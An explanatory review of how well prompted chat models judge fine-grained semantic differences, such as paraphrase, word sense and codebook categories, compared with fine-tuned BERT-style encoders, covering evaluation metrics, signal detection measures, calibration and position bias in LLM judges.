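# Limits of In-Context Learning for Fine-Grained Semantic Judgement in Large Chat Models

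## Judging small differences of meaning, and asking a chat model to do it

Large chat models such as ChatGPT can sort and compare texts given only a written request. Social scientists use them to categorize news reports, and developers use them to grade the answers of other models. Much of this work depends on small differences of meaning. Since 2023 researchers have been testing whether chat models can judge these differences well enough from an instruction and perhaps a few worked examples, or whether a smaller model trained on labelled data does better.

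The sentences "Shares in the airline fell 4% on Tuesday" and "Shares in the airline fell 14% on Tuesday" both imply that the price fell, so they are interchangeable for a reader who only wants to know whether it went up or down. They do not mean the same thing, because if one is true the other is false. Two sentences mean the same thing only if each follows from the other, a relation that Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, call bidirectional entailment.

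Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with smaller tuned models in *Can ChatGPT Understand Too?* and called this kind of gap a fine-grained semantic difference. The term covers any small difference in wording that changes the correct judgement, so whether a difference counts depends on the question. The difference between 4% and 14% matters when the question is whether two sentences mean the same thing, but not when it is whether the shares fell.

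Counting shared words doesn't help. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) used a simple word-matching measure as a baseline. If no word repeats within a sentence, the score is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two sentence lengths. The airline pair shares seven words out of eight and scores 0.88. The first sentence means the same as "The carrier's stock lost 4% of its value on Tuesday", but that pair scores only 0.45.

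### The forms the task takes

The simplest version of the task gives a model two texts and asks whether they mean the same thing, yes or no. Dolan and Brockett built a corpus for this question from 5,801 pairs of news sentences. Two raters judged whether the sentences in each pair, at a high level, "mean the same thing", and a third settled disagreements. A stricter standard, bidirectional entailment, would have left mostly pairs that were practically identical word for word. Both raters accepted a pair in which only one sentence mentions that the man named as Mr. Weill's successor was also his longtime confidant. A yes or no answer therefore depends on how much difference the judge tolerates.

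A similarity score makes that choice explicit. Cer and colleagues used a scale from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent). They averaged five people's ratings to get the gold label, the human answer they used to score each system. A pair gets a 4 if some unimportant details differ and a 3 if important information differs or is missing. The airline pair therefore gets a 3 instead of a 4 if the size of the fall counts as important.

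The question can also concern a single word. *XL-WiC* (2020) gives the example of "justify" in "Justify the margins" and "The end justifies the means". Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) introduced the yes/no version of the task in *WiC*, where the model must answer whether the word has the same sense in both sentences. In an older version, the model gets one sentence and chooses the word's sense from a dictionary's list. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) point out in *WiC is Not WSD* that the list fixes how finely the model must distinguish senses, while the yes/no question leaves this unstated.

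Social scientists usually need categories, which they define in a codebook, a document of definitions and rules for annotators. Different codebooks can define the same word differently. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives the example of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. One news report can thus have two correct labels. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) includes two definitions that differ in only one clause, with the stricter one counting an assassination only if the target dies. This small difference in the rule changes the correct label for a report of a failed attempt, even though the text of the report stays the same.

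Finally, a model may have to pick the better of two answers to a question. The answers may be equally fluent and differ only in one figure, which is wrong in one of them. A language model that grades, compares or labels a model's output is called an LLM judge.

### From a prompt to a label

Halterman and Keith print an example prompt that opens by describing the model as an expert political scientist sorting news from Pakistan. Twelve categories follow, with their definitions and clarifications, then the news report, and finally a reminder to write only the name of the best label.

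A prompt may include demonstrations, which are labelled examples placed between the instruction and the item. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, established the terminology. Zero-shot prompting gives the model an instruction and no demonstrations. Few-shot prompting adds some, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments, which was as many as would fit in GPT-3's prompt. A codebook entry may itself contain illustrative examples, which blurs the distinction a little in practice, but Halterman and Keith still call such a prompt zero-shot.

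The model then generates its answer. This type of chat model is a decoder, which computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, adds one token, and repeats the process. If the model is instructed to reason first, that reasoning becomes part of the text on which the label depends. The output is prose, so someone still has to turn it into a label. In Halterman and Keith's example, the small open model Mistral-7B generated the category name followed by an explanation, although it had been instructed to give only the name. Their program took the first string that matched a valid label.

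None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. Brown and colleagues called the process in-context learning, in which the model adapts to a task from the text of the prompt, which may be an instruction, a set of demonstrations or both. Some later writers use the term more narrowly. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, reserve it for learning from examples in the input. *Learning without training* (2025) describes the output as effectively the same as if the model had learned rapidly from the context, although its weights stay fixed. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one that it met in training. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the model does not retain what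 it learned from one call to the next unless the user supplies it again.

### From a text to a label in a tuned encoder

An encoder model turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of writing an answer. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained BERT, the best-known encoder, on unlabelled text by hiding some of the words and having the model predict them from the words on both sides. To compare two sentences, BERT takes them as one sequence, with a special marker at the start and another between them. Every token can draw on every other, so the "4%" in one sentence and the "14%" in the other can affect each other's vectors directly. After the last layer, the vector at the opening marker, called C, represents the whole pair. It has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT.

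A new output layer holds one row of 768 weights for each label. Multiplying C by a row entry by entry and adding the results gives that label's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If "same" scores 2.0 and "different" scores 1.0, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the system outputs "same". The two scores are equal at the decision boundary, which separates the cases that receive one label from those that receive the other.

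Fine-tuning is further training that puts this line in a useful place. If the gold label for the pair is "different", the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that label, here −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty across the whole labelled set. With two labels, the output layer adds only 1,536 weights, but Devlin and colleagues let all of the model's roughly 110 million weights change. According to Brown and colleagues, fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

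So the tuned encoder learns where the annotators drew the line, including any unwritten conventions that show up consistently in the labels. A prompted chat model has to get that line from the prompt or from its earlier training. Researchers can fine-tune chat models on labelled examples too, so the contrast is as much between two ways of using a model as between two kinds of model.

### Scoring the answers

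Accuracy is the share of answers that match the gold labels. If annotators marked 90 of 100 sentence pairs "same" and 10 "different", a model that always outputs "same" has an accuracy of 90% but finds none of the differences.

F1 is harder to inflate in this way. Suppose another model labels eight pairs "different" and six of them are. Its precision, the share of its "different" labels that are right, is 6/8, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of the truly different pairs that it found, is 6/10, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. The model's accuracy is 94%, and its F1 for the label "same" is 0.97. A single F1 for the whole task therefore depends on how the researcher averages over labels. Macro-F1 counts both labels equally and gives 0.82 here, while weighted F1 counts them by their frequency and gives 0.94. For a study of small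 differences, the informative figure is the F1 of 0.67 for the label "different".

Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, is the appropriate measure for similarity scores. If the gold scores for four pairs are 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a model outputs 2, 3, 4 and 5, every score is two points too high, but the Pearson correlation is 1 because the points lie on a straight line. Spearman's correlation, as *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) explains, compares only the rankings. If the model instead output 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 4, Spearman's correlation would still be 1, but Pearson's would fall to 0.80. Neither measure shows whether a model's scores fall on the right side of a cut-off between "same" and "different". With a cut-off at 3, one of the four pairs counts as "same" under the gold scores, but three do under the first model's scores.

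All of these measures treat the gold labels as correct, so it matters how often people agree on them. Dolan and Brockett's raters agreed on 84% of pairs, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. About two thirds of the pairs were finally labelled equivalent, and two people who answered "same" at random two thirds of the time would agree on 56% of pairs (4/9 for "same" plus 1/9 for "different"). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-annotator agreement, divides the observed agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here that gives (0.84 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.64. Dolan and Brockett reported 0.62, which they took as a sign of how difficult the rating task was.

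### Where a wrong answer can come from

If a model outputs "same" for the airline pair and the gold label is "different", the answer is marked wrong whatever the cause. Tai and Li (2026) argue in *When F1 Is Not Enough* that an overall F1 score cannot distinguish between the possible causes, which matters because they call for different remedies.

When a model outputs "same" for two sentences that report a fall but give different figures, it may have failed to detect the difference, in which case its output would be the same whatever figure the second sentence gave. Or it may have detected the difference but not counted it as a difference in meaning. Such a model could list both figures correctly and still output "same" because both sentences report a fall. A model can also make distinctions that are too fine. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, annotators counted two uses of "club" as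 one sense, an organised group, while the model separated a social or sporting club from a decision-making body.

In other cases the prompt never gave the full rule. "Do these sentences mean the same?" doesn't specify whether a difference in amount counts as a difference in meaning. Tai and Li observe that human coders often learn such conventions through training and discussion, and that the conventions are never written into the codebook, which may be all a prompted model has. Clearer wording can fix this if the existing definition already covers the case. Otherwise, someone has to decide what to measure and add a new criterion.

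A model may not follow even a complete rule, because it has a concept prior, an idea of the category that it had before it was given the user's definition. Given CAMEO's rule and a report of a rally in support of a politician, it might output "protest" because that is how people commonly use the word. Halterman and Keith regard this as a threat to the measurement's validity, since the labels would then describe the everyday concept instead of the one the researcher defined.

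The gold label may be wrong. Dolan and Brockett replaced sums of money, days and some other details with generic tags before the raters saw the sentences, then restored the original words in the published corpus. Two sentences that differed only in a sum of money would have looked identical to the raters, so a model that labelled them "different" could lose a point for a correct answer. To tell such cases from the model's errors, Tai and Li read the text, the written rule, the gold label and the model's output side by side, and check which label the rule supports.

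Correct answers need the same scrutiny. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* that a correct label may come from the supplied definition, from associations with the category's name, or from patterns in the demonstrations. These normally lead to the same answer, so an ordinary test cannot show which of them produced it.

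## ChatGPT against tuned BERT models on sentence pairs

In February 2023, Zhong and colleagues tested the 31 January version of ChatGPT on eight tasks from GLUE, an English-language benchmark that researchers had long used to rank BERT-style models. Three of the tasks test how close two sentences are in meaning: MRPC, Dolan and Brockett's corpus of news sentences; QQP, which pairs questions from Quora; and STS-B, which uses the 0-to-5 similarity scale. Three others test entailment in some form, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The last two test whether a sentence is grammatical and whether its sentiment is positive.

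ChatGPT received an instruction but no demonstrations. The baselines were BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained longer on more text. Both were tuned on the full training set for each task, in base and large sizes. Because access to ChatGPT was limited, the test used only 25 items from each class and 50 pairs for STS-B.

ChatGPT averaged 78.7, close to BERT-base's 79.2 but well below RoBERTa-large's 87.8. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, ChatGPT got 88% right and BERT-base 70%. On the Quora questions ChatGPT got 78% and BERT-base 80%, but on MRPC ChatGPT got only 66% against BERT-base's 90%. If ChatGPT had equalled BERT-base on MRPC and scored the same everywhere else, its average would have been 81.3, higher than BERT-base's.

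ChatGPT's errors on MRPC were mostly on pairs that were not equivalent. ChatGPT and BERT-base each recognised 22 of the 25 pairs that the raters had called equivalent (88%), but of the 25 non-equivalent pairs, BERT-base got 23 right (92%) and ChatGPT 11 (44%). Zhong and colleagues print two of these ChatGPT failures. In both, as in the airline pair, the sentences report a change in the same direction but give different figures. Zhong and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT picked up the coarse similarity but was insensitive to the fine-grained difference. Two examples are too few to show how many of the 14 errors were of this kind.

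ChatGPT had a related problem with similarity scores. Its scores were usually further from the gold scores than BERT-base's, especially for pairs below 2.5, and it had particular trouble around 2.5. Zhong and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT could not find the right decision boundary without tuning on STS-B, but the task has no boundary, since it asks for a score and the researchers measured correlation. ChatGPT's Pearson correlation was close to BERT-base's (80.9 against 83.0, on a scale of 100), but its Spearman's rank correlation was further behind (72.4 against 81.9). So ChatGPT was also putting some pairs in the wrong order, which moving a cut-off would not fix.

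### What a different prompt repaired

Zhong and colleagues then changed the prompt but not the model. They tried adding one or five demonstrations, asking for a step-by-step answer, and adding demonstrations that gave the reasoning before the label. ChatGPT drafted this reasoning and the researchers edited it.

They give the breakdown by class only for the plain instruction, but for most of the other prompts it can be calculated from accuracy and F1, because there were 25 pairs in each class. With five demonstrations, for instance, 76% accuracy means 12 errors in 50 pairs. F1 is twice the number of correct "same" labels, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the number of errors. The reported F1 of 77.8 therefore requires 21 correct "same" labels, since 42 / (42 + 12) = 0.778. The other 17 correct answers must be "different".

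| System and prompt | MRPC accuracy | Equivalent pairs right (of 25) | Non-equivalent pairs right (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, instruction only | 66% | 22 | 11 |
| ChatGPT, one demonstration | 66% | 16 | 17 |
| ChatGPT, five demonstrations | 76% | 21 | 17 |
| ChatGPT, "step by step", no demonstrations | 78% | 18 | 21 |
| ChatGPT, five worked examples | 82% | 20 | 21 |
| BERT-base, tuned | 90% | 22 | 23 |

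With one demonstration, ChatGPT got six more of the non-equivalent pairs right and six fewer of the equivalent ones, so its accuracy did not change. It had become stricter without getting better at telling the two kinds apart, a distinction discussed in the next section. Asking it to answer step by step nearly doubled the number of non-equivalent pairs it got right, even though the request contained no labels and so no information about where the raters set the threshold for equivalence. With five worked examples, ChatGPT got two fewer pairs right than BERT-base in each class.

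The similarity scores improved even more easily. A single demonstration raised Spearman's correlation from 72.4 to 87.0, above BERT-base, and five worked examples raised it to 90.2, compared with 91.1 for RoBERTa-large. Five worked examples also brought ChatGPT's average over all eight tasks to 86.2, only 1.6 points below RoBERTa-large. The well-known 44% result comes from one prompt, and the same paper contains much of the evidence that it is not a fixed limit of the model.

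### How much 25 pairs can show

ChatGPT's score of 11 out of 25 on non-equivalent pairs is a rough estimate of its true rate. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 63%. The interval for BERT-base's 23 out of 25 is 75% to 98%.

The gap between ChatGPT and BERT-base is much harder to attribute to chance. ChatGPT made 14 errors on these pairs and BERT-base made two. The evidence for a difference is weakest if the systems had no errors in common, meaning that only ChatGPT got 14 of the pairs wrong and only BERT-base got two others wrong. Even in that case, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time if the systems were equally good.

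With worked examples, ChatGPT got 41 of the 50 pairs right and BERT-base got 45. Even if BERT-base was right on every pair that ChatGPT got right, two equally good systems that disagreed on four pairs would split them four to nothing, in one direction or the other, one time in eight. So the test can't establish whether a gap remained. ChatGPT's 82% was also the best result from five alternative prompts, so it probably overstates ChatGPT's accuracy a little. The similarity result is even weaker evidence, because with 50 pairs the interval around ChatGPT's original Spearman correlation of 72.4 runs from roughly 55 to 84, which includes BERT-base's 81.9.

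Zhong and colleagues anticipated this objection and reran one task, RTE, on the full data. ChatGPT's score with the plain instruction fell from 88.0 to 83.8, though it still gained from worked examples, reaching 89.9. The four-point drop matters for the claim that ChatGPT beat every BERT-style model on entailment. *NeoBERT* (2025), which collects published GLUE scores, lists RoBERTa-large at 86.6 on RTE, higher than ChatGPT's full-data score without worked examples. Zhong and colleagues did not rerun MRPC, the task on which they made the stronger claim.

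The BERT scores that Zhong and colleagues measured on their small MRPC sample hold up. *NeoBERT* lists 88.9 for BERT-base and 90.9 for RoBERTa-large, each about a point lower. If the 24-point gap is misleading, the BERT scores are not the reason.

Part of the accuracy gap between ChatGPT and BERT-base on MRPC comes from the mix of pairs. Zhong and colleagues sampled equal numbers of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, but about two thirds of MRPC's pairs are equivalent. ChatGPT got 88% of the equivalent pairs and 44% of the others right, which at MRPC's ratio gives an overall accuracy of 73%. BERT-base got 88% and 92%, which gives 89%, so the gap shrinks to 16 points. ChatGPT still does little better than a program that always answers "same", which would score 67%.

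### Was it the wording, the labels or the training?

Zhong and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether the two sentences "have the same semantics". They had tried five prompts on the sentiment task, found little difference, and settled on one wording for each of the other tasks. This was risky for paraphrase. In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) put three versions of the question to Llama 3 8B, a small open chat model. Its error rate on MRPC's 1,730 test pairs was 23.6% when they asked whether the sentences were "paraphrases", 37.5% when they asked about "expressing the same content", and 45.9% when they asked about "semantically equivalent". Changing one phrase therefore shifted the error rate by up to 22 points, nearly as much as the gap between ChatGPT and BERT-base.

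The prompt's wording, however, probably doesn't explain why ChatGPT answered "same" too often. Llama became stricter when the prompt said "semantically equivalent" instead of "paraphrases". Its average error fell from 9.3% to 1.2% on sets made up only of non-paraphrases, but rose from 11.8% to 41.0% on sets made up only of paraphrases. ChatGPT's prompt said "the same semantics", which is closer to the strict wording and so would be expected to produce too many "different" answers, though ChatGPT might respond to the phrase differently from Llama. ChatGPT also did about as well as BERT-base on the Quora questions with exactly the same wording. The wording may still have affected the number of errors, since nobody knows how a second wording would have changed the 44%.

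Faults in MRPC's gold labels don't explain the errors well either. Dolan and Brockett's raters saw generic tags in place of sums of money, which would have led them to label some pairs "same" wrongly. A model would be marked wrong on those pairs for being too strict, but ChatGPT's errors were on pairs that the raters had called different even by their tolerant standard. The raters did disagree on 16% of pairs, though, and some of BERT-base's lead must come from having learned how such pairs were usually labelled.

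Zhong and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's insensitivity "might be related to a lack of human feedback on this aspect" during training, but they did not test this, which would require comparing versions of the model trained with and without such feedback. Their own results make it an incomplete explanation at best. When asked for a step-by-step answer, ChatGPT got 21 of the 25 non-equivalent pairs right with no added feedback or change to its weights, so it could already tell many of these pairs apart. Feedback may still affect how closely a model compares two sentences when nobody asks it to be careful.

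### Similarity and paraphrase since 2023

Later models have most clearly overcome the weakness in scoring similarity. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) compared ten prompted language models with 26 embedding models, which turn each text into a vector separately and measure similarity by the angle between the vectors. On ten similarity datasets, including STS-B, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an average Spearman correlation of 88.5 with no demonstrations, statistically tied with the best embedding model at 88.8. Even the weakest language model averaged 81.0. These embedding models are general-purpose systems, whereas the 2023 encoders were tuned on STS-B alone, but the results make it hard to argue that chat models as a class are still bad at grading similarity. However, running the full set of 37 tasks cost $154 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11 cents with an embedding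 model of about the same overall quality.

El Assadi and colleagues tested yes/no judgements on four datasets of text pairs, covering duplicate questions, paraphrases from Twitter, legal texts and entailment. The best embedding model scored 87.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro 83.2 and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash 86.3, and the researchers again found no significant difference between the two kinds of system. The comparison favoured the embedding models, because the researchers followed the usual convention of giving each one the cut-off that worked best on the test answers, while the language models had to set their own.

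A prompted model can now beat a tuned one on ordinary paraphrases. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) tested two systems for filtering machine-written dialogue continuations by whether they meant the same as the human original. On 400 items that the researchers labelled by hand, a GPT-4 model was right 98% of the time and a tuned encoder-type system 85%. However, the tuned system had learned entailment from a general corpus and had never seen labels for this task, so it lacked the main advantage that BERT-base had in 2023. The sentences were also short, and the paper calls the task simple.

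None of these studies tested a 2026 model on MRPC, so there is no current figure to compare directly with the 44%. The closest result is Llama 3 8B, which reached 76% accuracy on the full test set when the prompt used the word "paraphrases". That is well below a tuned BERT, but Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and Michail and colleagues ran a compressed version.

### Pairs built to be confusing

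PAWS is a harder test of small differences. Its sentence pairs come from swapping words within sentences and from translating sentences into another language and back, so the two sentences in a pair share nearly all their words whether or not they mean the same thing. For example, a pair might be "The bank sued the insurer" and "The insurer sued the bank."

Prompted models did badly on PAWS in 2024. On the multilingual version, PAWS-X, Michail and colleagues measured error rates between 38% and 45% for Llama 3 8B, depending on the wording of the prompt. Always answering "different" would have given an error rate of 44%. Adding four demonstrations to the prompt reduced the lowest error rate to 33%. XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, had an error rate of 15% after tuning on PAWS.

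When Michail and colleagues then tried the tuned encoder on other data, it lost most of its advantage. It labelled as paraphrases 47% of the STS pairs that people had rated 3 or lower, which are clearly not paraphrases, compared with 13% for Llama with its worst prompt. On MRPC it was wrong 33% of the time, no better than always answering "same". Tuning had taught it to handle PAWS pairs, and the researchers suspect that it had overfitted to the way those pairs were constructed. The 2023 comparison calls for similar caution, since BERT-base's 92% on MRPC's non-equivalent pairs came from tuning on MRPC.

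Some of the PAWS labels are doubtful. In one pair, the first sentence puts 568 wz.1902 guns in the Polish inventory, and the second puts 568 Polish guns in the inventory of "wz. 1902". The gold label is "different", which is right if you read the second sentence literally. Llama answered "same" with all three prompts, apparently treating the second sentence as a clumsy statement of the same fact, and Michail and colleagues are inclined to agree.

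Labelling errors are too rare to explain most of the prompted models' disagreements with the gold labels. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had four language models, including GPT-4, label 160 PAWS pairs jointly. The models disagreed with the gold label on 36 pairs. Two experts reread those pairs and sided with the models on 10 of them, or 6.2% of the sample, and with the original label on the other 26. Correcting the labels raises the models' joint accuracy from 78% to 84%.

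The correction mattered more when Nahum and colleagues pooled PAWS with three datasets of summaries, dialogue and fact-checking, two of which had far more label errors than PAWS. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, while that of DeBERTa, a tuned encoder, fell from 76% to 73%. A second version of DeBERTa, trained on entailment before it was tuned on these tasks, stayed at 87%, ahead of GPT-4. The method also favours the prompted models somewhat, because the experts reread only the items on which the models had disagreed with the gold label and so missed any label errors that had raised the models' scores.

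### When the number is the question

In conditional similarity, a rater scores two sentences from 1 to 5 on one stated aspect, such as the colour of an animal or the number of people. Some aspects therefore involve numbers, which also caused trouble in MRPC. Tuned models still had a small lead on this task in 2025. In *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) found that ratings from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had Spearman correlations of 62 and 66 with careful human ratings. A small model tuned on the original training data reached 68.5. Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o clarify the wording of the aspects, and averaged the two chat models' ratings with the original human ones to make better training labels. The small model tuned on these labels reached 73.9 on a test set with similarly clarified wording, which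 was higher than either chat model's score.

The original human ratings were poor. Zhang and colleagues checked 300 and judged 23% of them inaccurate. Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, had already relabelled the whole validation set, and their ratings differed from the originals on 55% of the items. In one of their examples, the aspect is the number of people, and each sentence describes a single tennis player. They raised the rating from 3 to 5.

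Much of the confusion came from numbers. When one sentence mentioned two people and the other three, some raters gave a high score because the numbers were close, while others gave a low score because they weren't equal. All of them could see the difference, but the instructions didn't say how much it should count. Tu and colleagues resolved this with a rule that puts equal numbers at one end of the scale and unequal numbers at the other, with a score of 3 for cases that the text leaves open, such as "3" against "several".

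## Failing to see a difference and drawing the line in the wrong place

A model may wrongly answer "same" because it can barely tell equivalent pairs from non-equivalent ones, or because it needs very little evidence of similarity to give that answer. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, provides separate measures of these two problems.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that each pair of sentences produces some amount of evidence for "same", and that the judge answers "same" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Equivalent pairs tend to produce more evidence than non-equivalent ones, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c indicates a bias towards answering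 "same", and a positive c indicates a bias against it.

Both come from two error rates. The hit rate is the share of equivalent pairs that the judge labels "same", and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-equivalent pairs that it labels "same". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

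In the 2023 test on news sentences, ChatGPT had a hit rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 56%. The z values are 1.17 and 0.15, so d′ is 1.02 and c is −0.66. BERT-base had the same hit rate but a false-alarm rate of only 8%, which gives a d′ of 2.58 and a c of 0.12.

| System and prompt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, instruction only | 88% | 56% | 1.0 | −0.7 |
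| ChatGPT, one demonstration | 64% | 32% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| ChatGPT, five demonstrations | 84% | 32% | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| ChatGPT, "step by step" | 72% | 16% | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| ChatGPT, five worked examples | 80% | 16% | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| BERT-base, tuned | 88% | 8% | 2.6 | 0.1 |

With the plain instruction, ChatGPT discriminated less well than BERT-base and answered "same" too readily for a balanced sample. Low sensitivity was the larger problem, because even with a neutral threshold, ChatGPT's d′ of 1.02 would have given it about 70% correct instead of 66%, still far below BERT-base's 90%.

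Whether ChatGPT answers "same" too readily depends on the material. In the full corpus, where equivalent pairs outnumber the others two to one, leaning towards "same" when the evidence is weak improves accuracy. For that mix and a d′ of 1.02, the most accurate criterion is ln(½)/1.02, or −0.68, which is almost exactly ChatGPT's. Someone looking for small differences would still want a stricter criterion for "same", because missing a difference is the worse mistake for that purpose.

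These estimates are rough because there are so few pairs. The 95% interval for d′ is about 0.2 to 1.8 for ChatGPT and 1.6 to 3.5 for BERT-base. The differences in d′ between the ChatGPT prompts could therefore be due to chance.

The formulas also assume that the evidence is equally spread for both kinds of pair. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models on factual questions over 168,000 trials and found unequal spreads in all of them. In the instruction-tuned models, a change of 1 in z(false-alarm rate) went with a change of only 0.52 to 0.63 in z(hit rate). If the figure for ChatGPT on paraphrases were 0.6, a stricter threshold that cut its false alarms to 32% would lower its hit rate only to 79%, raising d′ to 1.3 without improving its discrimination. A small change in d′ between two prompts is therefore weak evidence that one of them improved the model's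 discrimination.

### How the answer step moves the line

A prompted model expresses its judgement as a word, and some words are more likely than others even before it reads the item to be judged. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace et al., 2021) found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the demonstrations, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common in its training text. When the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, the smallest GPT-3 tested labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. With another prompt, reversing the order of two demonstrations cut its accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. On a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 output "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

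The threshold was usually in the wrong place. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 answered "positive" far too often at the normal 50% cut-off, but it would have been right 94% of the time with a cut-off of 68%.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, needs no labelled data. They put a meaningless input such as "N/A" where the item would go and record the label probabilities. An unbiased model would give each of two labels 50%, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. They then correct the probabilities for real items:

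q = softmax(Wp + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

Here p holds the label probabilities for the real item and p_cf those for the meaningless one. In effect, the method divides each label's probability in p by its probability in p_cf and picks the label with the largest result. Suppose the meaningless item "N/A" gets 0.70 for "same" and 0.30 for "different", and a real pair gets 0.60 and 0.40. Without correction, the answer is "same". Division gives 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 for "same" and 0.40/0.30 = 1.33 for "different", so the corrected answer is "different".

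With two labels, this amounts to raising the cut-off for "same" from 0.50 to 0.70. The ranking of pairs by similarity does not change, so the method can correct a misplaced criterion but cannot add sensitivity. Consistent with this, calibration with no demonstrations raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on sorting news by topic from 43.9% to 73.9%, but left its accuracy on the entailment task RTE at 57.8%. With eight demonstrations, calibration changed RTE accuracy from 66.2% to 65.5%.

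A meaningless input can also give a poor estimate of a chat model's bias, as Villuri, Shaik and Doboli found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026). They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model, 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. Half were valid. The rest differed from a valid conclusion by one edit, usually a switch between a positive and a negative statement. The model answered "YES" every time. Contextual calibration raised accuracy only from 50% to 55.9%, and the estimated bias varied widely with the choice of meaningless input. A threshold fitted on labelled items raised accuracy to 81.0%, as did a threshold set at the median, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%, mostly by moving the threshold.

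Larger models in the same family hardly had this problem. Qwen3-4B was right 93.2% of the time without correction. Qwen3-8B scored only 84.8%, but that was because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

The order of the options also affects where a model draws the line. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, OLMo 2 labelled 89% of short chat messages "AI" with the options in one order and none with the options reversed. Across all models and texts, reversing the options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and d′ by only 0.16.

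Telling a model how common each label is also moves the criterion, though not by a predictable amount. Laubrock changed the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, which should shift the log-odds of the answer "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77. Before post-training, all six models shifted by about half that amount or less. After post-training, five of them shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount.

When a judge compares two answers, the equivalent fault is a preference for the first or second position. This preference changes the verdict only when the answers seem close in quality, so it does the most harm where the differences are small. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins departed from 50%, with every pair judged in both orders. The departure was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Frontier and reasoning models were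 generally less biased, but two of three newer reasoning judges, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, reached 5 points or more. The third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a departure of 3.8 points.

The direction of the bias can also change for the same model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model's verdict depended on the order in 329 comparisons, and in 273 of those it chose the second position in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 908 such comparisons and chose the first position in both orders only once. A correction estimated on one task may therefore make verdicts worse on another.

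### What coarse scores and ties throw away

The common safeguard against position bias is to show each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. This removes the bias, but it also turns many small preferences into ties.

Whole-number scores lose information in a similar way. Suppose a judge using a scale from 1 to 5 gives one answer a 62% chance of a 3 and a 38% chance of a 4, and another answer a 95% chance of a 3 and a 5% chance of a 4. If the system keeps only the most likely score, both answers get a 3. The probability-weighted averages, 3.38 and 3.05, preserve the difference. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the two methods and found that the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

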